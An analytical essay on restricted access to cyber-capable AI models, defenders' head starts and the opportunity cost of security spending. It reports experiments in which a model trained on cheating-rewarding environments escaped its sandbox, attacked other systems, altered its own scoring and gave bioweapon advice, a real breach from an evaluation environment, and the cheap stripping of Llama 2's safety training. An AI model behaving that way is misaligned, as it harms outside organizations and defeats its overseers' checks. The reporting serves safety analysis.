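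But most of these users didn't get the strongest tools. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers of its Daybreak program. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved users models trained for hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack:

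| Access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| The same model through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue users can still review code, analyze malicious software and test patches, but for writing exploits they are hardly better off than the public. Both tiers require identity checks, monitoring and a legal promise to do only authorized work. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key.

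OpenAI released the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and promised it to the rest within weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were also among Glasswing's first partners.

OpenAI has offered far more money than Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for recipients including water systems, local governments, community banks and open-source projects, starting in the United States. OpenAI also decided to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price.

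Another program, OpenAI's Patch the Planet, pays more attention to the people who fix open-source software. More than 30 projects, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL, had joined when TestingCatalog reported on it. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the findings, remove duplicates and write patches before the maintainers see the final work, which is what Pesoli and colleagues wanted companies to do.

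OpenAI now sells similar help to companies. In November it introduced some agents that investigate flaws and prepare fixes, and others that test whether a patch blocks the attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

### Have defenders become safer?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May is the most detailed account of results. The project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but Anthropic did not give the total number fixed. It published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

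| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but its severity ratings were too high in more than a third of the cases that people checked. Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the share at 6% (97 of 1,596) for flaws of every severity.

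Anthropic replies that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also concedes that many maintainers are overwhelmed and that a few asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. The flaws were probably less serious on average, but the comparison suggests that defenders who control the code may fix more flaws with ordinary AI than defenders without that control can fix with the best AI.

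Skeptics also doubt the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, describes a batch of findings that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

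Anthropic's best evidence for a large improvement is that the number of bugs found in Firefox rose more than tenfold, though Mozilla's new search system may account for part of the increase.

Keeping a flaw secret is reasonable while it has no fix, since publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic released digital fingerprints of many findings so that it can later prove it had them. But a fingerprint can't show how serious a flaw is, and outsiders couldn't repeat the search without access to the model. Since October, vetted researchers have been able to test newer Mythos models.

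Some evidence comes from public agencies that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, found six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. The team checked them on real systems and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA and its EU partner CERT-EU used several companies' models on 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. These numbers are small, but they come from agencies that don't sell AI models.

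OpenAI reports much larger figures for GPT-6 Cyber. It says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux's core code, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the project cost $1.2 million, which works out to about $1,300 per vulnerability. Outsiders have verified little of this so far. If that cost is right, an attacker with a similar model could also work very cheaply, which is a strong reason to restrict access.

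### Private gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depend on which models they are allowed to use. A security start-up that Anthropic turns down has to compete with CrowdStrike, which had access to Mythos Preview from the first day. Anthropic can also, at its sole discretion, limit or withdraw a customer's access if it sees that the customer has violated its policies.

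Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET think these companies are doing work that belongs to the government. They argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the federal government cut resources at CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, and AI companies filled the gap. A company's aim of limiting its own liability and bad publicity is narrower than protecting the country. A company can find a flaw and write a patch, but somebody still has to install the patch at a water plant that can't shut down.

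The objection is convincing about who should coordinate national defense but weaker about who should control access to a particular model, because governments can also use that power badly. After Anthropic released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, the US government used export controls to order it to suspend all access to them, then revoked the order. A foreign hospital that relied on Mythos 5 could have lost the tool through a decision it had no say in. For similar reasons, Pesoli and colleagues warn defenders against depending on a few frontier providers and recommend combining open-weight models with older security tools.

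Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its admission rules, hear appeals from rejected applicants, and include foreign governments. But in October Anthropic was still deciding whom to admit, with the US government's help at the top tier.

### Selling the cure

The companies also make money from the danger they warn about. Once their credits run out, Glasswing partners pay five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. OpenAI is giving its $1 billion as credit for its own products and wants recipients to use the credit within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if it can run the models for less than it charges. A town that builds its security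 around Daybreak during those six months may find it hard to give up when it has to start paying.

The companies warning of this danger have a commercial motive, but officials with nothing to sell have also reported attacks by AI agents. The motive does affect what the companies give away. Anthropic expects its first search to yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. At 14 hours per fix and $100 an hour, as in the earlier example, preparing and reviewing the fixes would cost about $5.5 million. Anthropic donated $4 million in cash and promised $100 million in credits, although bugs are now easier to find than people with time to fix them. In August it added $35 million for open-source security, also in credits.

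### Why not admit everyone at once?

Defenders get a head start only if attackers don't get the same model at the same time, so some users have to wait. Each new user also adds some risk. Suppose each admitted organization has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or letting a thief into its account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200 and more than 99% with 5,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will eventually need the most advanced tools. With that many users, a developer can't expect to prevent all misuse, so it has to be able to detect misuse and cut off the user. This is why Anthropic generally requires users in its program to let it keep records of their work.

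People outside the program can still benefit, since every clinic that installs a Windows update gets the fixes Microsoft has made. This is the best argument for admitting the makers of widely used software first. But Microsoft won't find a missing security check in a program that another firm wrote for the clinic, and neither company will help a town secure a server it has forgotten. People who update slowly may even end up worse off, because attackers can study the new patches to find the flaws they fix.

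JPMorgan Chase got its access partly to protect its own systems, and securing those systems does much less for a small bank that runs different software. OpenAI's subsidy for community banks came five months later. In the meantime, the small bank could have applied to Trusted Access for Cyber if it had staff to do the work.

### How long does the head start last?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Criminals can download such models and remove the safeguards, so this lag measures the chosen defenders' head start better than the few weeks it took OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to roughly match Mythos Preview on several tests.

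If attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview between 4 and 7 months after Glasswing's launch, the head start each group of defenders has depends on when Anthropic gave that group access.

| Group | Access began | Head start if the lag is 4 months | Head start if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners | 7 April | 17 weeks | 31 weeks |
| About 150 more organizations | 2 June | 9 weeks | 23 weeks |
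| Enterprise customers, through the scanning tool | 21 August | None | 11 weeks |
| Individuals and other approved defenders | 6 October | None | 5 weeks |

Access did widen, as the companies' supporters point out, but most of those who joined later got little or no head start with Mythos Preview. They are in a better position with newer models. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and people with Defense Access can use it without waiting another six months.

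The lag could be shorter or longer than AISI's figure. Ji and Lohn cite early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may already match OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on cybersecurity. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Even seven months looks too short to fix the open-source flaws. Six and a half weeks after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, which is about 80 a week, or fewer if some were reported before the launch. At 80 a week, reporting all 3,900 would take about 11 months. Maintainers then took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and users still had to install the update. Anthropic could double the rate by hiring more people to check findings, but the maintainers might not keep up.

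A large company that controls its own software can do much better. If it finds a flaw in the first week, spends two weeks on a fix and needs a month to install it everywhere, it finishes with ten weeks to spare even under the shorter lag. It can also start with the flaws attackers would want most. The head start is therefore most useful to organizations that were already good at security.

The National Academies reached a similar judgment about restricted access in general. They think that restricted access, export controls and limits on distributing models may slow the spread of dangerous abilities and gain time. But they doubt that these measures can last when technology spreads so quickly around the world, or would be enough on their own.

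Restrictions can also last too long. TechCrunch reported that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage in Daybreak Blue because attackers can use open-weight models without guardrails. If those models now write exploits as well as the ones OpenAI withholds from Blue users, the restriction protects nobody. A developer could address this by testing the best open-weight models every month and lifting each restriction once those models can do what it blocks.

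## Would the money and people do more against AI risk elsewhere?

Vetting users, reading bug reports and guarding model weights all take skilled people, who can't spend the same hours on other work against AI risk. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. It depends on where the next dollar would otherwise have been spent and what the next engineer would otherwise have worked on, which may not have been AI risk at all.

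### A very large budget and a very small one

The research firm IDC forecast that the world would spend $308 billion on security in 2026, about half of it in the United States (IT-Online's *Global security spend to top $300bn in 2026*, 2026). The latest forecast from its competitor Gartner is lower, at $247.5 billion (Software Strategies Blog). Little of this money protects AI. Gartner expects firms to spend almost $4.8 billion on securing AI systems in 2027, 68.7% more than in 2026 (IANS's *Global market for securing AI likely to reach $4.8 billion in 2027*), which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, or roughly 1% of Gartner's forecast for all security spending that year.

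Philanthropists spend much less on AI safety, though the sum is growing fast. The expected 2026 donations of the 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.9 billion. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. More than half of the $1.9 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These totals include some security work.

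The U.S. government tests advanced models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has about $15 million a year. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it, or $26 million for a limited version that runs basic tests.

| | 2026 |
|---|---|
| World security spending (IDC) | $308 billion |
| Growth in that spending since 2025 | $33 billion |
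| Philanthropic funding for AI safety | $1.9 billion |
| What CAISI needs, according to IFP | $84 million |
| What CAISI has | $15 million |

The world spends about $69 million on security every two hours, as much as CAISI's funding gap, but this comparison doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good. IFP estimated what CAISI's tasks would cost, but not how much risk each one would remove. If the first $11 million of new money, which would pay for the limited version, brought half the benefit, each of those dollars would do about five times as much good as each of the remaining $58 million. The benefit per dollar of security spending varies at least as much. A hospital that has never listed its computers may get more from its first $50,000 of security spending than a bank gets from its next $5 million.

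### Whose money is it?

Most of the $308 billion was never available for work on AI risk. If a bank cancels a $1 million security project, the money goes to branches or shareholders. Even if 1% of that money would otherwise have gone to AI safety research, funding the project cost that research only $10,000.

When a philanthropist who funds only work on AI risk pays for the same project, the whole million comes out of other work on AI risk. The effect is harder to judge when a frontier developer pays, because the money might otherwise have bought chips for a larger model, and someone who thinks larger models are dangerous would see diverting it as a benefit. When the government pays, the money may come from other kinds of research. IFP suggests that CAISI's extra funding could come from its parent agency's general research account, which would leave less for other measurement science.

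The objection is therefore strongest against security grants from funders of AI safety. Even for them, money may not be the main limit. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expects to keep turning down good proposals to focus on its most important bets, so a security grant still has to be better than other good proposals.

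### What did 150 engineers leave undone?

Security teams are short of people. In Australia, 54% are understaffed, according to a survey in IDM Magazine's *2026 $7.5B Security Spend Signals AI Arms Race*. A company that wants to expand its security team quickly has to take people from other jobs.

In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Most new product features had to wait. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the details until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

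IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, 150 people for three months would cost about $13 million, nearly as much as CAISI's annual budget. But few of them would otherwise have gone to CAISI. They would have built features for Anthropic's customers, and the researchers would have trained more capable models. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the security work took little away from other work on AI risk. However, Anthropic says security took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, and gives no breakdown of that research.

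Anthropic also needed engineers at the same time to check its reinforcement learning tasks, called environments, because some of them reward cheating. By spring, it was producing environments faster than its people could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

To see how much checking training tasks matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that reward cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' systems. It was also willing to alter its own scoring and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic sells behaved as badly. Anthropic ran these tests itself, using another model to simulate the results of every action, and it doesn't believe cheating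 is the only cause of such behavior. Still, the experiment is good evidence that checking training tasks can remove part of a danger that containment only holds back. An engineer who could do either job well therefore gives up valuable work on one by choosing the other.

Anthropic admits that its security push also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and its models broke into other organizations from one of those evaluation environments. Adding another engineer to the 150 on the internal network would not have helped, but assigning one to check the testers' internet connections might have.

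### Defense that costs more than the crime

Some security spending achieves so little that almost any other use of the money would be better. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compared what criminals earn from various crimes with what those crimes cost everyone else. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, and defending against it cost much less. But crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, while defenses and indirect costs came to at least ten times as much.

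Spam was the most extreme case. In 2010, the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million. Preventing spam probably cost over $1 billion, and a third of that is more than 120 times what the owners earned.

Anderson and colleagues also estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and $400 million on catching cybercriminals. Because a few gangs were behind many incidents, they recommended spending less on anticipating crime and more on arresting the criminals. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 update, reached the same conclusion.

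Spending far more on defense than criminals steal can still be worthwhile, because the defenses may be the reason criminals steal so little. Suppose criminals take $2 from each person and defense costs $20. The defense was worth buying if people would otherwise have lost more than $22 each, but nobody can observe what they would have lost. The data cover ordinary crime, whereas the main reason to guard model weights is fear of a rare and enormous loss. Arrests are a poor substitute for guarding weights, since police can't arrest a foreign intelligence agency. Arrests are more useful for clinics worried about criminal gangs, as long as the gangs live somewhere that will prosecute them.

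Security budgets also omit the time people spend following the rules. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it far outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. If the rules take each person two minutes a day, a firm of 1,000 people who work 230 days a year at $60 an hour loses $460,000 of working time a year. Even useful measures can be expensive in this way. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that Google lost over $1 million of working time whenever its staff had to restart their computers for one kind of update.

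Herley's argument is about users' own losses, but when a clinic receptionist reuses a password to save herself some trouble, the patients bear most of the risk. The better response is usually to remove the chore, for example by replacing a dozen passwords with one hardware key.

### Dangers that need no break-in

Even perfect security would barely reduce several of the dangers people fear from AI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security separately from alignment and from safeguards, which are meant to prevent dangerous use of the company's products.

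A criminal with a paid account doesn't need to steal the model. Identity checks make him easier to catch, but the developer still has to recognize harmful requests from customers who pass those checks. Persuasion is even harder to stop with security measures. A fraudster can ask a model for ten thousand friendly letters to pensioners, each of which would look harmless to a security team, and the pensioners who are deceived then send the money themselves.

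Misaligned systems may also do harm with access they were granted. If a hospital lets an AI system decide which patients to call in first, and it learns to favor those who are quick to treat, every action it takes will be within its permissions. Narrow permissions and good records limit the damage, but people who evaluate AI systems and people who know medicine still have to notice that the decisions are bad.

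Biological misuse of an open-weight model is the clearest case for spending elsewhere. Attackers don't need to steal such a model, and they can remove its safeguards. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, reports that his team removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Hardening a hospital's software would keep its computers running during an outbreak but wouldn't prevent the outbreak. Detecting new diseases early and producing vaccines quickly would help regardless of which model the attacker had used. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, still far less than it gives for AI.

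### Safeguards on a stolen model

Ladish's experiment also supports the main reply to the critics. If a thief can remove a model's safeguards so cheaply, the money spent on them is wasted once the weights leak. Ladish adds that people who steal a model are unlikely to follow the developer's plans for controlling it.

The argument also applies in reverse, however. A model stays harmless only if its safeguards hold (probability s) and nobody steals it (probability w). If these are independent, both happen with probability s × w. The table compares raising s by ten percentage points with raising w by the same amount.

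| | Now | Better security | Better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards (s = 80%, w = 50%) | 40% | 48% | 45% |
| Poor safeguards (s = 30%, w = 50%) | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Security is worth more when the safeguards are already good, so people who think alignment is going badly should find this reply less convincing.

Work on cybersecurity and work on other AI risks can overlap. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testing by the US and UK institutes has "materially improved the security of our systems". CAISI's tasks also include standards for secure government data centers. Funding CAISI therefore also funds some security work, so the choice between the two is less stark than the totals suggest.

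Ladish also argues that security is one of the more tractable problems in AI safety, because protecting weights needs no new fundamental science, whereas alignment may. That seems right for protection against criminal gangs. But RAND's experts couldn't agree that anything would work against the most capable states, so the return on spending to stop them is also uncertain.

### Does hardening pay off even if AI risk is overstated?

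Supporters often call hardening a no-regret investment, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. This argument is persuasive for basic measures. For example, the Indian firm that kept its passwords in plain text should have fixed that years ago, regardless of any risk from AI.

But the claim weakens as the spending grows. Suppose a hospital's first $1 million of hardening prevents $1.5 million of losses from ordinary crime. The second million prevents $600,000 of such losses, plus another $800,000 if AI attacks become common. So the second million, unlike the first, pays for itself only if AI attacks become common. SL5 is the extreme case. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If no state ever tries hard to steal the company's model weights, most of that money will have bought very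 little.

A purchase that pays for itself can still be a mistake. If the hospital could have spent its first million on a scanner that brought $2 million in benefits, it gave up $500,000 by choosing security.

If hardening a hospital's systems saves the hospital more than it costs, the hospital has good reason to pay for it, and a grant may only replace money it would have spent anyway. A donor worried about AI does more good by funding protection that mostly benefits people other than the buyer, since firms buy too little of it. Fixing an open-source program that thousands of hospitals use is therefore a better candidate for a grant than protecting a single rich hospital.

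### AI as a source of labor

If people are scarce, AI might do some of the work, as it did when Mozilla searched Firefox for bugs. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. It suggests that companies focus for now on work that AI won't speed up much and work that lets AI do more later.

Suppose rewriting a developer's old software takes 50 engineer-years today but will take ten in two years because AI models will have improved. Waiting would save 40 engineer-years, or $14 million at IFP's price of $350,000 each. The developer should wait only if the expected losses from keeping the old software for two more years are less than that, and for a company with valuable model weights, those losses could easily be higher. This reason to wait doesn't apply to a shielded building, because better models won't speed up physical steps such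 as concrete setting.

AI can help with alignment research too, so cheaper labor favors security over its alternatives only if AI is better at security work. Some of the remaining work also needs human judgment. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

### One grant against another

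Suppose a philanthropist can give $20 million either to protect one developer's weights or to pay independent testers to look for misalignment in that developer's next model before its release. All the probabilities here are invented.

The security grant lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 15%, and a theft leads to a catastrophe 2% of the time. The grant therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points × 2%, or 0.10 percentage points. The testers lower the chance that the developer releases a dangerously misaligned model from 10% to 8%. Such a release leads to an equally bad catastrophe 3% of the time, so the testers reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points × 3%, or 0.06 percentage points.

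| What changes | Security grant | Testing grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Both kinds of catastrophe are half as likely | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Half of all thieves could get an equally good model elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| The developer would have paid for half the protection itself | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| The grant lowers the chance of theft only to 18% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The developer ignores half of the testers' warnings | 0.10 | 0.03 |

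People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on which grant is better, because halving both risks doesn't change the ranking. The testing grant becomes the better one if more than 40% of thieves could get an equally good model elsewhere, either from a careless competitor or as a free download. Open-weight models are perhaps 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so that could soon be true of a model that has been on sale since spring. It is less likely to be true of a model still in training, so a security grant should go to protecting the next model before the current one.
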